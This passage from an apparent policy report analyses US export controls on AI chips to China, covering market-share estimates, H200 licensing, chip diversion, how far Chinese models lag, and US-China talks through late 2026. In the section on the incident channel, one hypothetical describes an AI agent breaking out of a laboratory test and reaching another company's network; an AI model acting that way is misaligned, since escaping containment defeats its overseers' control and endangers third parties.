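The two firms cover different periods and products. In June, TrendForce made a forecast for the whole year and expected foreign sales to keep falling, while IDC measured six months that had already passed. TrendForce also counted chips that internet companies design for themselves separately, so comparing only its 56 per cent with IDC's figures leaves out a quarter of the market. The five Chinese suppliers named in IDC's count have a combined share of 47 per cent. Smaller Chinese and foreign companies share the remaining 19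 per cent, so the total Chinese share is between 47 and 66 per cent.

Measuring by value gives a different result again. A Chinese research group cited by Zhang estimated that Chinese companies supplied 6 per cent of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026, while China accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of demand. On those figures, Chinese companies could meet at most 20 to 30 per cent of China's demand by value, even if they exported nothing.

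Counting chips also treats weak and strong ones as equal. IDC's total does not separate Nvidia's models, but few can have been H200s, which had barely begun to arrive by July. If all of Nvidia's chips were H20s and all of Huawei's were 910Cs, Huawei supplied about 4.6 times as much processing power as Nvidia, while Nvidia supplied about 1.5 times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei. Which company leads the market therefore depends on the choice of measure, which US officials also struggled with when they set the export thresholds.

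None of these shares includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Japan, so they all understate how much Chinese developers rely on foreign hardware.

### When a permitted sale becomes a threat

A US ban on selling a chip to China shields Chinese chipmakers from competition, much as a Chinese import ban would, and lifting it exposes them to that competition. If all 879,000 chips approved by May had been H200s and had arrived within a year, they would have provided about as much processing power as Huawei's entire output of 910Cs over the same period at its early 2026 production rate.

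Beijing's interest in American offers to sell chips depends on what Chinese companies can already make. Beijing has the most reason to refuse a chip that is slightly better than Huawei's, because it would take customers from Huawei while adding little that China couldn't eventually supply itself. Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers "addicted" calls for selling this kind of chip.

| American product | Chinese substitute | Who in China gains from a US ban | Beijing's interest if the US allows sales |
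|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Ascend, with far more processing power but slower memory | Huawei and other chip designers | Discourage purchases |
| H200 | Ascend 910C, somewhat weaker | Huawei and other chip designers | Let in small batches |
| Blackwell | None comparable | Chip designers, but developers lose more | Harder to refuse |
| Advanced etching and deposition tools | Partial | Domestic toolmakers, at the expense of chip factories | Buy what Chinese toolmakers can't supply |

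The first two rows describe what happened, and the last two are inferences. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) supports the general argument. The consultancy judged in May that Beijing was buying time for domestic firms and would tolerate existing US controls unless Washington tightened them sharply. It also noted that Beijing cares most about self-reliance where a domestic alternative exists, even an inferior one.

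Chinese officials may have other reasons for restricting the H200. They may sincerely fear hidden tracking features, and bills in Congress to require location tracking give them some reason to. They may also be withholding approvals as leverage in talks. But neither motive fits especially well with the instruction to keep the chips in Hong Kong. A backdoor would be just as dangerous to a company's data there, and ByteDance can use a server in Hong Kong from an office in Beijing. The instruction fits better with an effort to reserve mainland data centres for domestic chips.

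### What Chinese developers want

The companies that train and run AI models would mostly prefer the better chip. In October 2026 a mainland university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the $25,000 assumed earlier for Nvidia's own price. Quotes for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year. Such high prices, when hundreds of thousands of chips are reportedly waiting nearby, mean that mainland buyers want far more of them than officials let in.

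Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong cannot power the chips that have to stay there, which makes the city a poor alternative. At their rated power, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of each server.

The small batches of H200s on the mainland are still useful for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. At the working rate used earlier, 10,000 H200s would take about nine and a half months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and under 12 days to repeat DeepSeek's V3 run. By admitting chips in batches of this size, officials let the leading laboratories keep training on Nvidia hardware while pushing the much larger business of running models onto domestic chips.

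Some developers also own chip companies that compete with Nvidia. Alibaba and its subsidiaries sought almost 950,000 American chips, but Alibaba also owns T-Head, which had a 7 per cent share in IDC's count, or about 140,000 accelerators in six months. Baidu, which owns Kunlunxin, is in a similar position. Each would like Nvidia chips for its own researchers but would prefer that potential customers of its chip business had fewer of them.

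Washington's reversals have also led cautious buyers to look elsewhere. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, leading Chinese developers indicated that they would move faster to chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to a report by the brokerage Orient Securities cited by Yicai Global. A brokerage has reason to be optimistic about the shares it covers, and Orient Securities acknowledges in the same report that training advanced models on Chinese chips remains a major challenge. But because neither government has promised that the H200 will remain available, a company that wants it for this year's model may still pay its engineers to rewrite next year's for Huawei's Ascend chips.

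## Whether controls slow China or speed its chip industry

Supporters say the controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power. Critics say the controls have given Huawei and its Chinese rivals a home market with little foreign competition. Both claims can be true because they concern different effects, which may occur over different periods.

### The two claims

Each claim compares China as it is with an imagined China that never faced the controls:

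- Scarcity: at a given date, Chinese developers can use less computing power than they would otherwise have had.
- Protection: at a given date, Chinese chipmakers make more chips, or better ones, than they would otherwise have made.

An invented example shows how controls could both slow China and speed its chip industry. It counts new chips in H100-equivalents, a common unit in this research, so a chip with three quarters of an H100's performance counts as 0.75. Without controls, China imports 2 million a year and domestic output grows by 30 per cent a year. With controls, imports fall to 0.5 million a year and domestic output doubles every year.

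| Year | Without controls (imports + domestic) | With controls (imports + domestic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 | 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 | 0.5 + 3.2 = 3.7 |

From the second year to the fourth, the controls both slow China and speed its chip industry. In the fifth year they backfire, because China adds more computing power than it would have without them.

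The result depends heavily on how fast imports would have grown. If they had grown by half each year instead of staying level, the controls would not backfire until the tenth year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that new AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If Chinese imports had grown that fast, a domestic industry that only doubled each year would never have made up for the lost imports.

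Controls on finished chips protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, which increases demand for their chips. But controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how many of those chips Chinese factories can make.

### Shares of the world's computing power

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, Epoch AI could work this out mainly from customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The US share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, so the average chip there had about half the power of the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect from rules that restrict chips by performance.

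Taiwanese customs records alone would miss chips made and packaged in mainland China. They also show where a chip was shipped, which may not be where its user is. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of known data centres in China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated the campus's electrical capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in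 Tennessee, has about 14 times the central estimate, and even the top of the range is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. One campus can't show how much computing power China has as a whole, but Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two others likely to match it.

Huawei also produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, in figures cited by Feith, of the Hudson Institute. That range looks low, because the 572,000 Huawei accelerators that IDC counted in the first half of the year would equal about 174,000 B300s if all were 910Cs. Some may have been weaker models, or contained dies that TSMC had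 made earlier. But even at that rate, Huawei's output for the full year would be only about 5 per cent of the American figure.

These numbers are consistent with the scarcity claim but do not prove it. American cloud companies have been spending more than anyone else, and the United States would probably lead by a wide margin even without BIS's rules. The rise to 78 per cent could reflect tighter controls, that spending, or both.

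### What developers say about shortages

Chinese developers have said fairly openly that they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

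The DeepSeek report is the strongest evidence of these because it ties a shortage to a specific weakness in one model. But it doesn't say how much computation DeepSeek would have used with unrestricted access to chips. Developers also have reason to blame a shortage for a disappointing product, and American laboratories complain of shortages too.

By November 2026 the pressure had increased. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers losing both chips and access to American models. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. But Beijing caused some of that shortage by keeping licensed H200s in Hong Kong.

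### Effects on the companies

The most careful study of American suppliers dates from April 2024, when economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined US companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell, and the economists found no sign that the companies had moved their supply chains home or to friendly countries. Triolo quotes the study's conclusion that the controls impose "significant costs" on the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. He also cites the conclusion of a November 2024 CSIS study that the controls risked speeding up China's relative gains.

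A sale lost by an American supplier does not necessarily go to a Chinese one, though. It may go to a Japanese company or not happen at all. The New York study also predates the H20 ban and the licensing of H200s. It supports the view that controls are expensive but does not settle whether they protect Chinese chipmakers.

Chinese companies' sales are more direct evidence, but other factors also raise them, such as the memory shortage behind much of CXMT's growth. Triolo argues that Chinese toolmakers have become strong enough to compete with American ones outside China. Subsidies and official pressure to buy Chinese equipment helped them over the same years, so their progress can't be attributed to the controls alone. State payments to companies for filing patents can likewise raise patent counts.

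A better test would compare Chinese companies making tools that the United States controls with Chinese companies that receive the same subsidies but make tools it doesn't control. If the first group grew faster after 2022, the difference in growth would be a fair estimate of the protection the controls provide.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure China's lag using open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese, so they are a rough stand-in for China as a whole.

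| Source | Test | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

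*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Epoch AI applied the same idea to cybersecurity tests alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models from six to seven months earlier.

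Part of the difference is due to timing, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after Epoch AI had published its figure. The lag was 64 days when the model was released, and it grows by a day every day until another open model does better. It can therefore look a month shorter or longer depending on the date it is measured.

The rest probably comes from what each test covers. Developers prepare for the general tests they know buyers look at, so those scores may overstate a model's ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't study in advance. Lambert (2026), drawing on experience in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, says that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with the same score. For a government worried about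 cyberattacks, six to seven months is the more relevant figure. That gap may also be closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, before it narrowed to four to seven.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the length of the tasks the best closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a three-month lag means the leading models can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as those the trailing models can complete, and a lag of six and a half months means about 2.3 times as long.

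None of the measures covers unreleased models, as Raschka notes. They also leave out closed Chinese models.

### Why a short lag settles little

A lag of a few months looks like a failure of the controls, and it is shorter than the gap in computing power would suggest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has nine times as much computing power as China. If both countries' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, China would take about 2.4 years to reach the present American level. Lambert is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead.

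The quality of a country's best model depends on its largest training runs. A country with a ninth of its rival's computing power can still concentrate it on a few of those runs, but this leaves less for experiments and for serving users. Parrack argues that this shortage matters more as AI improves, because computing power also determines how many AI workers a country can run. China could therefore be three months behind in the quality of its best model and years behind in how much AI its companies and armed forces can use.

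Chip shortages may also have encouraged Chinese companies to make AI models more efficient. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told Congress in April 2026 about several Chinese advances that make models cheaper to run. He said DeepSeek had developed a form of "attention", the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, that needs less computation and memory. Moonshot had built another version for texts of up to a million tokens. If shortages encouraged this work, the controls have a drawback that chip statistics don't measure. But both companies publish their methods, so American laboratories can use them too, on far more chips.

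The most disputed explanation for the narrowing gap is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

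The number of exchanges doesn't settle that argument. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A small amount of expert reasoning can improve a model much more than the same amount of ordinary web text, so the effect could still be large. But a company that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model, so it can follow closely but would find it hard to take the lead. Distillation also doesn't involve moving chips across a border, so a lag shortened by it would be weak evidence of whether the chip controls work.

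American companies have been restricting access to their models, so the lag should lengthen over the next few months if distillation was the main reason it was short. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Washington moved against diverted and rented chips in the same month. A longer lag in 2027 could be due to any of these three changes, so it would not show that distillation was the main reason.

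### Rented and diverted chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end more likely. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million. The post's upper bound is the world's rentable computing power minus the share of known American users, so it mostly reflects how little is known. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 led US officials to look more closely at these rentals in August.

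Other chips entered China in breach of the controls. Estimates of how many vary widely:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

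Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how an estimate of the AI chips diverted to China combines two calculations. The first starts from public allegations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving about 530,000. The second uses journalists' reports on the size of the market inside China and gives about 700,000.

The detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI could narrow it only to between 10 and 80 per cent. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. The three estimates also support one another less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

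Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with diversion but does not prove it, because countries often disagree about the origin and value of goods for innocent reasons.

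CNAS judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that diversion on this scale "significantly undermines" the controls. By Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding the central estimate for diversion and the lower one for rental brings the total to about 2.5 million, so more than half came from chips that China wasn't supposed to have or that were outside its borders. The short lag of 2026 therefore reflects controls with large gaps and isn't evidence of what stricter ones would do.

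### The Megaspeed inquiry

Much of the recent argument about diversion concerns one company, Megaspeed of Singapore. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than anyone else in South-East Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group. C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed rented computing power to large Chinese technology firms, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The rules generally allowed this at the time.

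Megaspeed is suspected of diversion because of a gap between two figures. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its total of alleged cases, measured in H100-equivalents, and they make up almost two fifths of it because most were Blackwell chips. If they turn out to be in a warehouse, the total falls to about 170,000.

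EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) sets out what the government has confirmed. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted or interfered with the inquiry, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of resisting action on the company. The imports were very large, but the authorities have not publicly established that the missing chips reached China.

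### China without the controls

China's localisation policy dates from 2014, so part of its chip industry's growth would have happened without the controls, although critics sometimes describe localisation as a reaction to them. After a decade of official encouragement, however, most private buyers still wanted Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. In 2024 and early 2025, Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20s, or roughly 1.5 million chips, while Huawei was selling Ascend chips with several times the H20's processing power.

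Chinese state support for the chip industry also grew after the controls began. The national chip fund's third round, in 2024, was slightly larger than the first two combined. Some of that increase may be due more to the American restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 than to the AI chip rules of 2022, and some would have happened anyway because of the AI boom.

Among the Chinese companies that the controls protect, toolmakers have probably gained the most. It is harder to tell whether Huawei has gained, because without the controls it could have kept using TSMC's best processes and might now have better chips, made in Taiwan. SMIC has gained Huawei's orders but lost the chance to buy EUV machines.

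Lifting the controls now would not make China rely on American chips again, because Beijing has learned to treat American supply as unreliable. The Institute for Progress doubted that H200 sales would do much to slow China's shift to domestic chips, and estimated that Chinese laboratories could use such chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones at 50 per cent higher cost. Beijing has admitted the H200 only in small batches, which supports the institute's doubt but has so far prevented most of the gain in computing power.

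On present evidence, the controls have deprived China of far more computing power than they have helped it make. That could change without Huawei matching Nvidia, because Huawei's extra output would only have to exceed what China would otherwise have imported. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Huawei now makes about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, so its output relative to Nvidia's would have to grow about fivefold to replace that share. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030, but think the controls on tools and memory will restrict the most important ways it could expand.

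## What the US and China have negotiated since 2023

Washington and Beijing have never agreed on which chips China may have, although each now bargains with controls on goods the other needs. Their talks since 2023 have had four kinds of outcome:

- Exchanging information: officials tell each other about rules, risks or incidents, and neither government has to change anything.
- Pausing a measure: a government keeps a rule on the books but doesn't apply it until a set date.
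- Trading concessions: each government gives up something, such as a ban on software in return for shipments of magnets.
- Agreeing a limit: both governments accept that a technology, or one use of it, is off limits.

Only a negotiated limit would depend on the US and China sharing definitions. They can pause their rules without agreeing on what either rule is for.

| Date and place | Outcome | Kind |
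|---|---|---|
| August 2023, Beijing | Meetings on export control enforcement | Information |
| May 2024, Geneva | First government talks on AI | Information |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Limit |
| May 2025, Geneva | Tariffs cut by 115 points: 91 cancelled, 24 suspended for 90 days | Trade and pause |
| June 2025, London | Chinese rare-earth licences in return for chip design software and other goods | Trade |
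| October 2025, Busan | China's new rare-earth controls and the US 50 per cent rule suspended for a year | Pause |
| May 2026, Beijing | Plans for talks on AI, trade and investment | Information |
| September 2026, Washington | AI dialogue and incident channel | Information |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Limit, as US officials describe it |

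### The first talks

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, went to Beijing in August 2023 and set up an "export control enforcement information exchange". American officials described it as a way to explain their rules and reduce misunderstandings. Chinese officials could use it to ask about the rules but had no say in them, and Raimondo said she would not negotiate on national security. Seven weeks after the first meeting, BIS issued the October 2023 rule, which ended sales of the A800 and H800.

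The first government talks on AI, in May 2024, produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

The Lima commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest limit the two countries have agreed on. Both can identify the decision it covers, and neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. However, neither can inspect the other's command system, and the commitment still allows AI to detect an incoming missile or recommend a response. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and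 wants the two sides to identify red lines that both can accept.

### Geneva and London in 2025

In April 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100 per cent. China also began to require licences for exports of seven of the 17 rare earth metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths.

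In Geneva in May, both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. They cancelled 91 points and suspended the other 24 for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove non-tariff countermeasures taken "against the United States" since 2 April. American officials expected rare earth exports to resume. But China's licence requirement for rare earths applied to exports to every country, so China could argue that the promise didn't cover it. The day after the Geneva statement, BIS published its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, and China accused the United States of undermining the agreement. The United States then restricted sales of chip design software and other goods to China.

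The June talks in London ended this round. China agreed to approve qualifying rare-earth exports, and in return the United States lifted its restrictions on the software in early July. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had told Congress that chips were not part of the exchange, but Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the return of H20 sales in July to the deal on magnets.

That link supports the view that Washington used the H20 as leverage. It also means each government lifted a control it had justified on security grounds to get the other to do the same.

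### China's rare-earth controls and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the 50 per cent rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They added five elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), which would bring the number under licence to 12 of the 17 rare earths. They also covered processing technology and equipment, and some battery and graphite materials.

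For the first time, China also claimed control over certain goods made abroad, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A Japanese company selling a $10,000 magnet assembly to Germany could have needed Beijing's permission because of $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for US parts in a foreign product is 25 per cent, although BIS applies no minimum to some chipmaking tools.

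Under the October controls, Chinese officials would also decide case by case whether to license exports of rare earths for logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and AI with "potential military uses". A company could check a product's specifications against the chip thresholds, but not against the AI criterion. The controls also generally refused licences to foreign companies on China's control lists and their subsidiaries, using the same 50 per cent ownership test that BIS had just adopted.

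Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Negotiators then met in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi settled the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the 50 per cent rule. China's suspension paused the 0.1 per cent test before it was due to take effect on 1 December. Other concessions included a lower American tariff and Chinese purchases of soybeans.

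Their accounts of the deal differed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" its "current and proposed" controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. China's commerce ministry announced only that it would suspend the October measures. The White House expected China to issue general licences, which cover many shipments, and believed these would remove the older controls in practice, although China could later stop renewing them.

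### Where the suspensions stand

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but each government extended its own by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the 50 per cent rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China's suspension of its October controls, including those on industrial diamonds and battery technology, runs until the same date, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

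| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US 50 per cent rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth and battery controls of October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls on 16 US organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China's ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
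| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

The 16 organisations are on a Chinese list that resembles the Entity List. *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that exporters must still apply for a licence to supply them with dual-use goods. In practice, the suspension replaces a ban with case-by-case licence review. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters also still need case-by-case licences for dysprosium and terbium, two metals used in high-performance magnets.

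The short extension gives each government a reason to keep its side of the truce, because the other can bring back its own measure on the same day. It is much less useful to companies, because a factory that needs a new supplier of magnets may take years to find one, and a two-month extension doesn't help it plan. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle what follows.

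### The Beijing summit

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in his delegation. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. At the time, there were disputes over both American approval of the H200 and China's reluctance to admit it.

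The Chinese government presented AI as a larger part of the summit than Washington did. Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had announced that the presidents held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments. CSIS noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. However, Semafor reported that Bessent had described a plan for talks in a television interview. He wanted "best practices" to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

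Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the discussions before the summit were partly driven by Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Chinese officials at first dismissed the model as hype, but then began to worry that American companies could use such systems while China's networks remained exposed. Both governments therefore had reason to discuss misuse of AI, even though they disagreed about chips.

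Paul Triolo, in the same forum, thought the main purpose of the summit was for the two sides to reaffirm a pledge made in Busan that neither would take steps the other saw as a major escalation. The two sides did not appear to do so. When reporters asked about formally extending the truce, Greer replied, "We'll see about that", and said that both sides were willing.

The summit also created a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which is to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. The investment board could come closer than any AI dialogue to defining sensitive technology, though only for Chinese investment in the United States. Bessent, who will chair it, said it would keep "non-sensitive" investments from being referred to CFIUS. Cory Combs, of Trivium China, expects the difficult cases to include batteries. Officials might accept a Chinese battery in a family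 car but not in an AI data centre, or allow the materials but not the software that monitors them. The board would have to decide such cases one at a time, and its decisions could build up an unwritten, practical definition.

### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI match almost word for word, except that they use different names for the technology.

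| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. Xi may have accepted the term in conversation, but his government's list of outcomes from the visit, which appeared a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), never uses it.

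The more serious gap is in "incident", which neither account defines. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That wording excludes trivial faults but leaves several hard cases:

- Criminals use an openly published Chinese model to attack an American hospital. Washington may call this an incident, while Beijing may call it an ordinary crime by people it doesn't control.
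- An AI agent in an American laboratory breaks out of a test and reaches a Chinese company's network, but takes nothing. The laboratory may not know whose network it was.
- A military AI system misidentifies an aircraft, and an operator corrects the error. Reporting it would reveal a weakness.

The first case is already in dispute, since Bessent has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. A channel can still be useful without a definition, because an official who fears a misunderstanding can call. But unless both sides have agreed to a duty to report, silence on the channel doesn't show that nothing has happened.

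Washington has also limited the scope of the dialogue. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On those terms the two governments can exchange information but can hardly agree on a limit. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour this modest approach. They want technical experts to share best practices without negotiating a treaty, and they would exclude export controls from the talks.

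Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider loosening chip controls in return for an AI safety pact. Such a deal would give Beijing a concrete reason to accept limits, but China could abandon the pact in a day, while the United States couldn't take back chips it had already delivered. A staged deal, with small shipments after each step that both sides could check, would reduce that risk.

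### "Super intelligence" in American law

Four days after Xi's visit, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social media account, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

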